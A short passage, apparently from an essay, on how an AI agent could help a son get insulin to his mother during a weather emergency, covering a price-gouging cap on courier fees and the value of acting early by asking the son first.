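The price cap would probably apply as well. Section 396 covers medical supplies and companies that transport property, so if the courier normally charged $12, the fee shouldn't exceed $13.20 unless the courier's costs had risen. An agent that knew this could tell the son that a $30 quote was probably over the cap, but it shouldn't delay the insulin to argue over the price.

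The agent could have helped most a day earlier, when the street was only under a warning. A system built only to obey orders would have done nothing then. A better agent would have seen the warning, noticed that the mother was running low, and asked the son whether to send the insulin that afternoon.
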